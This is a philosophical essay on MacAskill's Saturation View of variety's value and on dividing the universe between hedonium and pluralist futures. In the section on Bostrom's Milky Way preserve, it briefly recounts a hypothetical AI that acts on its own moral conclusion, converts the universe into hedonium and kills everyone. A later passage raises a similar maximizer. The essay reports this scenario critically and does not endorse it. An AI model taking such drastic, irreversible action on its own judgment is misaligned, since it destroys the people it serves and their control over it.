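The clearest case is MacAskill's assumption that barely good experiences can light only a limited part of the landscape. Without it, enough barely good experiences of different kinds could light everything, and the repugnant conclusion would return. A commenter on Forethought's summary called the assumption an ad hoc patch and thought barely good lives might well be more diverse than excellent ones. MacAskill replies that if we find the repugnant conclusion repugnant, whatever variety those lives have can't be worth much. He also argues that some experiences, such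 as a flash of creative insight or an orgasm, can't be barely pleasant in the way a bike ride can. This second argument is better evidence because it doesn't start by rejecting the repugnant conclusion. But it shows only that some types of experience are never barely good, and the types that can be might still cover most of the landscape.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects more broadly that a theorist who draws the map and tunes it to their own intuitions will get the results they want from the formula. It adds that people find out which lives are worth living by trying them, so nobody can map the value of lives that nobody has lived. MacAskill could reply that philosophers test every axiology, including total utilitarianism, against intuitions. That reasonably defends his method, but a theory built to fit the intuition that variety matters isn't further evidence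 for that intuition.

The choice of map also affects how bad uniformity is. If the central cell of the toy model counted for ten times as much as any other, copies of one side type could reach 15 out of a possible 18, instead of 6 out of 9. If a hedonist put every pleasure into a single type, more pleasure would always be better, however repetitive, and the best future would again be hedonium. MacAskill rules this out by stipulating that no single type can light nearly the whole landscape.

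Livermore looks for a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on what answer anyone wants. He imagines experiences as points in a space with many dimensions, and measures how alike two experiences are by how much information one carries about the other. Nobody can calculate this yet, but some comparisons are easy. For example, two horses presumably have more similar experiences than a horse and an octopus. Even an exact measure wouldn't determine how quickly value should level off, so that would still require a moral judgement.

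MacAskill tentatively suggests basing the reach of a life in the landscape on personal identity. Derek Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, with the right kind of cause connecting you to your later self. If the cause doesn't matter, a perfect psychological copy of you that appeared by chance in a distant galaxy would still be you. The reach of your life might then cover only the possible lives that would be continuous with yours. Most people already accept that what happens in one part of a life can affect the value of another part.

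### Whether anyone gains

Elliott Thornley's objection that nobody benefits from the extra variety applies directly to the Saturation View, as does the related charge that only an imaginary spectator, looking at every life at once, could enjoy it. MacAskill insists that a world's pattern can matter, and he also compares the people who lose out to moments within a life. If you choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, your later self could complain about getting second best. In his replies for Forethought, MacAskill says this complaint misunderstands the value of the life as a whole. But your later self is still you, and shares in whatever makes your life better. A stranger with a less happy life doesn't share in what makes the universe better in this way, unless we accept MacAskill's suggestion that we are all living one life.

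MacAskill and Livermore both keep the Pareto principle for cases where variety stays the same. If everyone has the same types of experience in two worlds, and one world is better for someone and worse for nobody, that world is better. MacAskill uses the same restriction to answer a worry about inequality. If a billion people all lead similar, moderately good lives, the view can favour giving extra resources to one of them, making that person a wealthy tycoon. Because welfare isn't part of an experience's type, this is an improvement only if the tycoon's life differs from the others in kind, and not just in wealth or happiness.

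Valuing variety can also conflict with treating people equally. Livermore imagines a medicine that can save either a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, homogeneous group. Valuing variety gives us a reason to save the small group. MacAskill sees a similar danger in applying his formula to whole lives, because we might then help someone unusual rather than someone ordinary who is worse off and would gain more. He prefers to apply it to experiences, which should reduce the problem, since even very unusual people have many ordinary experiences.

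Livermore prefers to count whole lives rather than experiences. In one of his examples, Abe has experiences X, Y and Z, Betty has X, Y and Y, and Caleb has X, Z and Z. In a second world, all three have X, Y and Z. Each experience occurs three times in both worlds, so a theory that counts experiences treats the worlds as equally varied, even though everyone in the second leads the same life. MacAskill's version could therefore rate a universe full of copies of one long, rich life fairly highly.

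### Aliens and the value of what we add

On the Saturation View, if distant civilisations have already had a certain kind of experience a huge number of times, having it once more here adds little to the value of the world, even though it feels just as good to whoever has it. A commenter on Forethought's summary found this very hard to accept, especially because we can probably never learn what distant aliens experience.

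MacAskill replies that aliens make a difference to the calculation only if their experiences resemble ours. When two populations occupy entirely separate parts of the landscape, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. He adds that if it takes trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the limit, ordinary populations are too small for the effect to show. The commenter had anticipated this point about size, arguing that population ethics is full of cases with enormous numbers, including the repugnant conclusion, so a theory designed to avoid that conclusion should also give plausible answers in other enormous cases.

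The view also has difficulty avoiding uniformity when the universe is already large and varied. Suppose aliens in the toy model already have 1,000 units of welfare of each outer type, and we can add either 60 units of one side type or 54 units spread over all eight. The varied option was clearly better in an empty universe, but here the copies add more value, about 0.000091 compared with about 0.000077 for the varied experiences. Either addition is so small compared with what already exists that φ is nearly straight over that range, so the option with more welfare is better.

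If aliens have already produced the whole range of possible patterns evenly enough, the best thing for us to add is many copies of a single pattern. Tarsney and Thomas proved a similar result about average utilitarianism, although their proof doesn't cover theories that value variety.

An infinite universe could contain infinitely many experiences of every type. Every point in the landscape would then have reached its limit, and nothing we did could make the world better. A reader of Forethought's replies thought this was worse than the trouble infinity causes for theories that keep separability, which at least let us call a local change good. MacAskill acknowledged in his draft that we may well live in such a universe. He leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. An extra good experience would then make an infinitely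 small improvement, enough to break a tie between worlds that are otherwise equally good. But the next copy would improve the world by almost exactly the same amount, so this wouldn't restore the preference for variety.

The view works better if only some types are infinitely common. On this view, adding a few new kinds of life to an infinite monoculture makes the outcome better, even though total welfare is infinite either way. Someone unsure whether every type is already infinitely common could act as if some weren't, because their choice would make more than an infinitely small difference only in that case.

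### Suffering that counts for less

MacAskill thinks very bad worlds provide the strongest argument against his view. If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, each additional instance of a common kind of suffering counts for less. Suppose the toy landscape contains only 60 units of suffering of one side type, for a value of −5.45. More suffering of that type can never lower the value to −6, so it can subtract less than 0.55. One good experience of a side type, with a welfare of 1, adds about 0.86. Creating that experience along with any number of further tortures would therefore make the world better. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem.

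If he put a limit on good but let suffering add up without one, a tiny probability of a vast enough amount of suffering would outweigh a near-certain utopia, and enough lives that were only slightly bad could outweigh any amount of bliss. Both are versions of the problems he introduced the limit to avoid.

MacAskill argues that anyone who maximizes expected value and puts a limit on badness will have a similar problem. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. You can do nothing or take a gamble that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If the existing suffering is close enough to the limit, this view implies that you should take the gamble.

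Livermore treats common and rare suffering alike, because a larger population in torment seems worse than a smaller one even if all its members lead the same life. Baum and Owe tentatively think it would be better for three people to suffer the same kind of agony than three different kinds, but they don't trust their intuitions about this. MacAskill mentions a version of his view that treats all bad experiences as one type, so that a variety of tortures is no worse than the same amount of one torture. But if the total badness of suffering still had a limit, this version would make it more common for additional suffering to count for little, since every kind of suffering would reduce the importance of every other kind.

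A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's replies thought the view would make factory farming matter less than many people assume. This needn't follow if saturation is soft and the limit on badness is very distant, because billions of animals with similar experiences would still be far from the limit. Dolorium, however, might be near the limit. If one galaxy of identical agony almost reached the limit for its type, a universe full of the same agony would be hardly any worse.

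### A narrower target

MacAskill also connects the view to the fragility of value. Katja Grace doubts that it would be hard to specify a future much better than Yudkowsky's endless replay of one experience. In the Forethought replies, MacAskill answers that even a much better future could achieve only a small fraction of possible value. A future full of joyful and diverse lives would still leave out the kinds of experience specific to AI and alien minds if all those lives were human in origin and inspiration.

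MacAskill's assumption that each experience has a tiny reach makes the target very small. If one experience can light at most one part in 10²⁴ of the landscape, then 10²⁰ different experiences can light at most a ten-thousandth of it. Letting everyone pursue their own good might not help, because they could all settle on the same few best experiences. MacAskill suggests that people might have to agree to live differently for the sake of variety.

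This is a different kind of fragility from Yudkowsky's. On the Saturation View, a future that leaves out one kind of experience loses at most the value that only that kind could add. In the toy model, it loses almost nothing when resources are plentiful, because neighbouring types light the missing type's cell. A human-like future falls far short only if most of the available value lies in experiences unlike any that humans could have, and on MacAskill's approach that depends on how much we decide those experiences are worth.

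## Dividing the universe between those who want hedonium and those who do not

Hedonists and people who value variety might not need to settle their dispute if both could have nearly everything they want. A civilisation could fill almost all of the reachable universe with hedonium and still leave a galaxy, or thousands of galaxies, for other kinds of life.

### Bostrom's Milky Way preserve

Bostrom suggests a division like this in *Superintelligence*, while discussing what goal to give a powerful AI. One option is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and let it work out what that is. If it discovers that an act is right only if it produces the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering, it might convert the accessible universe into hedonium. Everyone would probably die, because simulating human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

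Bostrom imagines converting everything into hedonium except "a small preserve, say the Milky Way". A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure, while humans and other animals could thrive in the Milky Way for billions of years. He says he would be inclined to choose this.

Bostrom assumes that hedonistic utilitarianism is true only for the sake of the example. He would still want to preserve the Milky Way, even though the theory makes this wrong. He concludes that someone with this preference doesn't put morality above everything else but can still give it great weight, partly because preserving the galaxy gives up so little "in fractional terms".

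Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disputes the last step. He argues that the other hundred billion galaxies become hedonium whichever option we choose, so only what happens in the Milky Way should affect the choice. Keeping the Milky Way as a preserve might mean that 10²⁴ beings thrive there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, this would be far worse than any other wrong anyone has committed on Earth. Häggström suggests that the fractional argument may be like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but doubts that it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

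This objection assumes that the value of bliss in one galaxy doesn't depend on how much bliss there is elsewhere, which hedonistic utilitarians accept. But the fraction of the universe they give up matters even to them if they can't be sure of getting all of it. Giving up one galaxy in a hundred billion is worthwhile if it raises the chance of converting the rest by more than about one in a hundred billion. The preserve could therefore be worth accepting for hedonists who need other people's consent, even if Häggström is right about someone who can decide alone.

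### What each side would gain

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) compare three ways to divide resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. Humans could have everything, the digital minds could have everything, or the digital minds could have 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider the third option about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary people might consider it at least 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because digital minds would make the civilisation so rich that 0.01% of its wealth would be an enormous fortune.

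To see when both sides should accept such a deal, suppose that a hedonist's value grows in proportion to the resources that become hedonium. Suppose also that a pluralist, who values things like love, knowledge and variety as well as pleasure, can get 99% of their maximum possible value from one millionth of the resources. That is 20,000 galaxies, on Forethought's estimate that 20 billion are reachable. In the table, each side's best outcome scores 1, and we assume that neither side gets any value from the other's use of resources.

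| Outcome | Value to the hedonist | Value to the pluralist |
|---|---|---|
| Everything becomes hedonium | 1 | 0 |
| The pluralist gets everything | 0 | 1 |
| An even chance of either | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The pluralist gets one millionth | 0.999999 | 0.99 |

If the alternative is a contest with even odds, the division nearly doubles each side's expected value. Both sides still prefer the division when the odds are uneven, as long as the hedonist's chance of winning is between 1% and 99.9999%.

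A pluralist who was 99.9% sure of winning would want more than a millionth of the resources, but still a very small share. Suppose the value they get from a share s is s/(s + k), with k at about one hundred-millionth, so that a millionth of the resources gives them 99% of the value of having everything. They would then accept about one hundred-thousandth. Nash bargaining, a standard formula that picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains, would give them about one ten-thousandth if each side was equally likely to win. This happens to match the humans' share in Shulman and Bostrom's example.

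Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a deal that divides the universe the same way as Bostrom's. People with ordinary moral views turn the Milky Way into a "common-sense utopia", and total utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies. In this version the division is a voluntary trade, which could happen even if one group were much smaller. Many people would value our own solar system more than a distant one, while a hedonist wouldn't care where the bliss was.

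*No Easy Eutopia* argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Its sequel, *Convergence and Compromise*, asks whether people might reach that range anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone will come to share the right values, since even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. They are more hopeful about trade between people who still disagree. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After considering the arguments in the sequel, he raised this to between 5% and 10%.

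### When both sides want more galaxies

The bargain depends on the pluralist needing very little. If the pluralist's value also grows in proportion to resources, a millionth of the universe gives them only a millionth of what they want. Each side can gain a galaxy only by taking it from the other, and their scores always add to 1. Splitting the universe in half gives each side 0.5, the same as they could expect from an even contest. They might still split it to avoid the risk or damage of a fight, but neither would gain from the division itself.

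Two such groups can do better than splitting the universe if they find what Forethought calls a "hybrid good", a use of resources that both value. Suppose one group wants bliss and the other wants wisdom, and a mind that is both blissful and wise produces 80% as much of each as a specialised mind using the same resources. Filling the universe with these minds gives each group 80% of what it would get from controlling everything, compared with 50% from an even split. But wisdom probably requires memory, learning and language, some of the faculties that Bostrom's hedonist AI removes to save resources. If keeping them meant that the same amount of bliss took ten times the resources, the hedonists would get only 10% and would do better to insist on half the universe.

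Even a perfect hybrid would give each of two equally powerful groups only twice what it could get by splitting the universe. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that a hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal for a hundred value systems, which probably doesn't exist. Similar values don't necessarily make a hybrid easier to find. Two groups who both care about worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Hedonists who disagree about which kind of hedonium is best could have the same problem.

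Achieving variety may also take far more than one galaxy. On MacAskill's Saturation View, each experience covers only a tiny part of the range of possible experiences. Suppose there are 20 trillion kinds of experience worth having, and one galaxy can produce enough of a thousand of them. A pluralist would then need all 20 billion galaxies to cover them all. With 20,000 galaxies, they could cover only a millionth of the kinds. Over this range, they would therefore want more resources just as steadily as the hedonist does.

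Hedonists might prefer sharing the pluralist's future to dividing the universe. If a wide range of blissful minds produced 90% as much pleasure per unit of resources as the best design, filling the universe with them would give the hedonist 90% of the value of their ideal future and the pluralist nearly all of theirs. If the varied minds were only 1% as efficient, the hedonist would get 1% and refuse. So whether they can compromise depends on how much more efficiently the best design produces pleasure than varied minds do, which nobody knows.

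A pluralist who gets a tiny fraction of what they want may still have a wonderful galaxy. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that measuring futures as fractions of the best possible one can make good futures sound barren. Our world without any harm or pain might be only a tiny fraction as good as the best future, but the people in it wouldn't find their lives hollow.

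The timing of the bargain also matters. People tend to satisfy their easily satisfied wants first, so as they get richer, more of their spending goes to whatever they still want more of, which need not be altruistic. Forethought mentions people who might want endless copies of themselves, shrines to their own image, or galaxies to keep as collector's items. Before the galaxies have owners, such people might give up their claim to the rest in exchange for a promise of lasting comfort, but once they are comfortable, only the offer of more galaxies will persuade them.

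Hedonists could therefore have many rivals for the distant galaxies. Forethought roughly estimates that if one person in a thousand wants to promote the good, these altruists will make up about one in a hundred of the people whose wants keep growing with their resources. If all the altruists were hedonists, and everyone whose wants keep growing had equal power, about 1% of the contested galaxies would go to hedonium.

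### When one side hates what the other would build

The table assumes the pluralist is indifferent to the hedonium beyond their borders. But some people may think it makes the universe worse, for example because they believe it degrades what minds could be. Let b be how bad a universe full of hedonium would be for the pluralist, on the scale where their own ideal is worth 1. The division is then worth about 0.99 − b to them. An even contest is worth 0.5 − 0.5b, so they should accept the division only if b is less than 0.98.

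Mild distaste therefore wouldn't prevent a deal. A weak pluralist should accept even if they hate hedonium, because they would probably have to live alongside it anyway. If the hedonists had a 90% chance of winning, the pluralist should accept the division unless b was more than 8.9. A strong pluralist has less reason to compromise. Forethought warns that majority rule could let most people ban something a minority values highly. They might forbid hedonium even in galaxies they had no plans to use.

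Hedonists may also object to the preserve. Bostrom's preserve contains animals, and if they suffered a lot, the preserve could be worse than an empty galaxy by hedonist standards. The two sides could agree to limit suffering in both regions. Shulman and Bostrom think any compromise should include measures against the efficient production of misery, since humans can thrive without it and nearly everyone wants to avoid it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* suggests that people who prioritize reducing suffering could benefit from trade with people who have other aims.

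A group that cares about suffering is also easy to threaten. Someone could demand galaxies in return for not building dolorium. If dolorium could produce a hundred times as much pain per joule as hedonium produces pleasure, the pain from carrying out such threats with 1% of the universe's resources would cancel all the pleasure from the other 99%. Forethought considers threats a serious problem for its hopes about trade, and isn't confident that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.

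A deal also has to last, and a strict hedonist who controls everything outside the Milky Way would still see the Milky Way as wasted matter. But taking it would add almost nothing to their share. If they already held 99.9999% of the universe and would lose it all if the attack failed, they should attack only if they were more than 99.9999% certain of winning. Shulman and Bostrom consider a different safeguard, a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement and design their successors to want the same. The simplest hedonium couldn't uphold an agreement, because it has no plans or wishes beyond its own bliss.

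### Dividing resources when we are unsure

A single person who can't decide between hedonism and pluralism faces a similar problem. One philosopher appealed to this kind of uncertainty in replying to the critic who had imagined a universe of happy butterflies. He was optimistic that hedonistic utilitarians among effective altruists wouldn't replace rich, happy lives with hedonium, because they take seriously the possibility that their theory is wrong. The critic conceded that the worry applied only to people who would follow the theory to its strangest conclusions, and that how many would do so was an open question.

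Suppose someone gives hedonism a 10% chance of being true and pluralism a 90% chance, and scores the best outcome on each theory as 1. Turning everything into hedonium has an expected value of 0.1, and giving everything to the pluralist's future has an expected value of 0.9. Leaving a millionth for the pluralist's future and turning the rest into hedonium has an expected value of about 0.991, because the pluralist's value levels off so quickly that a millionth of the universe is enough for about 99% of the maximum.

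The result changes if the two theories share a common scale on which far more is at stake if hedonism is true. Suppose the best hedonist future is worth 10³⁰ units and the best pluralist future 10¹². A 10% chance that hedonism is true then gives the hedonium universe an expected value of 10²⁹. Setting aside a millionth of the resources as a preserve would lose 10²³ to gain less than 10¹². Even if the chance that hedonism is true were one in a billion, the loss would be 10¹⁵, still about a thousand times the gain. Under the earlier formula for the pluralist's value, no smaller preserve would be worthwhile either. So someone who is almost certain that hedonism is false could still have to turn everything into hedonium.

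Shulman and Bostrom note that some ways of handling moral uncertainty might imply that all resources should go to super-beneficiaries, even if this probably isn't the best use of them. They find it more plausible that we should set something aside for existing humans, even if we think it would probably be better not to. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019) argues that we can't draw practical conclusions directly from moral uncertainty, partly because there are many reasonable ways to compare value across theories.

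We could avoid these comparisons by following whichever theory we find most likely, a rule called My Favourite Theory. This leaves very little room for hedging. If pluralism is the only alternative, someone whose confidence in hedonism drops from 51% to 49% would switch from converting everything, including the Milky Way, to making no hedonium for its own sake. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* shows that the rule can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite choices, according to every theory the person considers possible. He finds the same problem in other approaches that avoid comparing theories, including some that normalise each theory's scale (scoring every theory's best outcome as 1 is one way to normalise).

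People rarely follow expected value to such extremes, so it's reasonable to predict that real hedonists would hedge. That prediction is less reassuring about a maximizer that gives hedonism some chance of being true and measures value under every theory on the same scale.

### Variety that nobody supplies alone

Even if everyone wanted a varied universe, they might not create one. In his replies to comments on the Saturation View, MacAskill imagines many future beings who each try to make their own life as good as possible. They might all choose the same best life, or one of a few similar ones, and so produce a uniform universe that none of them wanted.

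MacAskill calls variety a possible "moral public good", something many people want to exist for moral reasons but no single person cares enough to provide alone. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and filling it with copies of their favourite life is worth 1 to them. Filling it with a rarer kind of life is worth only 0.99 to the owner, but each galaxy filled this way also adds 0.0001 for each of the million people, because they all care a little about variety. Someone who switches alone loses 0.01 and gains 0.0001, but if everyone switches, each person loses 0.01 and gains 100.

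Each person would do even better if everyone else switched and they didn't. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this problem. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if one person refuses. If it needs only 90% of people, each of them can hope that enough others will sign. Some might even alter their own minds to stop caring about variety, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought prefers a government that can tax people to pay for goods they vote for, with power spread widely enough that many others match each person's contribution. Such a government could use the money to create unusual kinds of minds, which would add variety without anyone having to give up their favourite life.

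Coordination wouldn't help if people always spent the same share of their resources on moral causes, however much good those causes did. Forethought thinks much charitable giving today works this way.

Hedonium could also be a moral public good, as Forethought suggests. Suppose each of the million people valued any galaxy of hedonium at 0.001, a thousandth as much as their own galaxy filled with their favourite life. If they all gave up their galaxies to hedonium, each would value the result at 1,000, compared with about 101 under the agreement on variety. People who cared only slightly about bliss, and even less about variety, could therefore vote to turn all million galaxies into hedonium.
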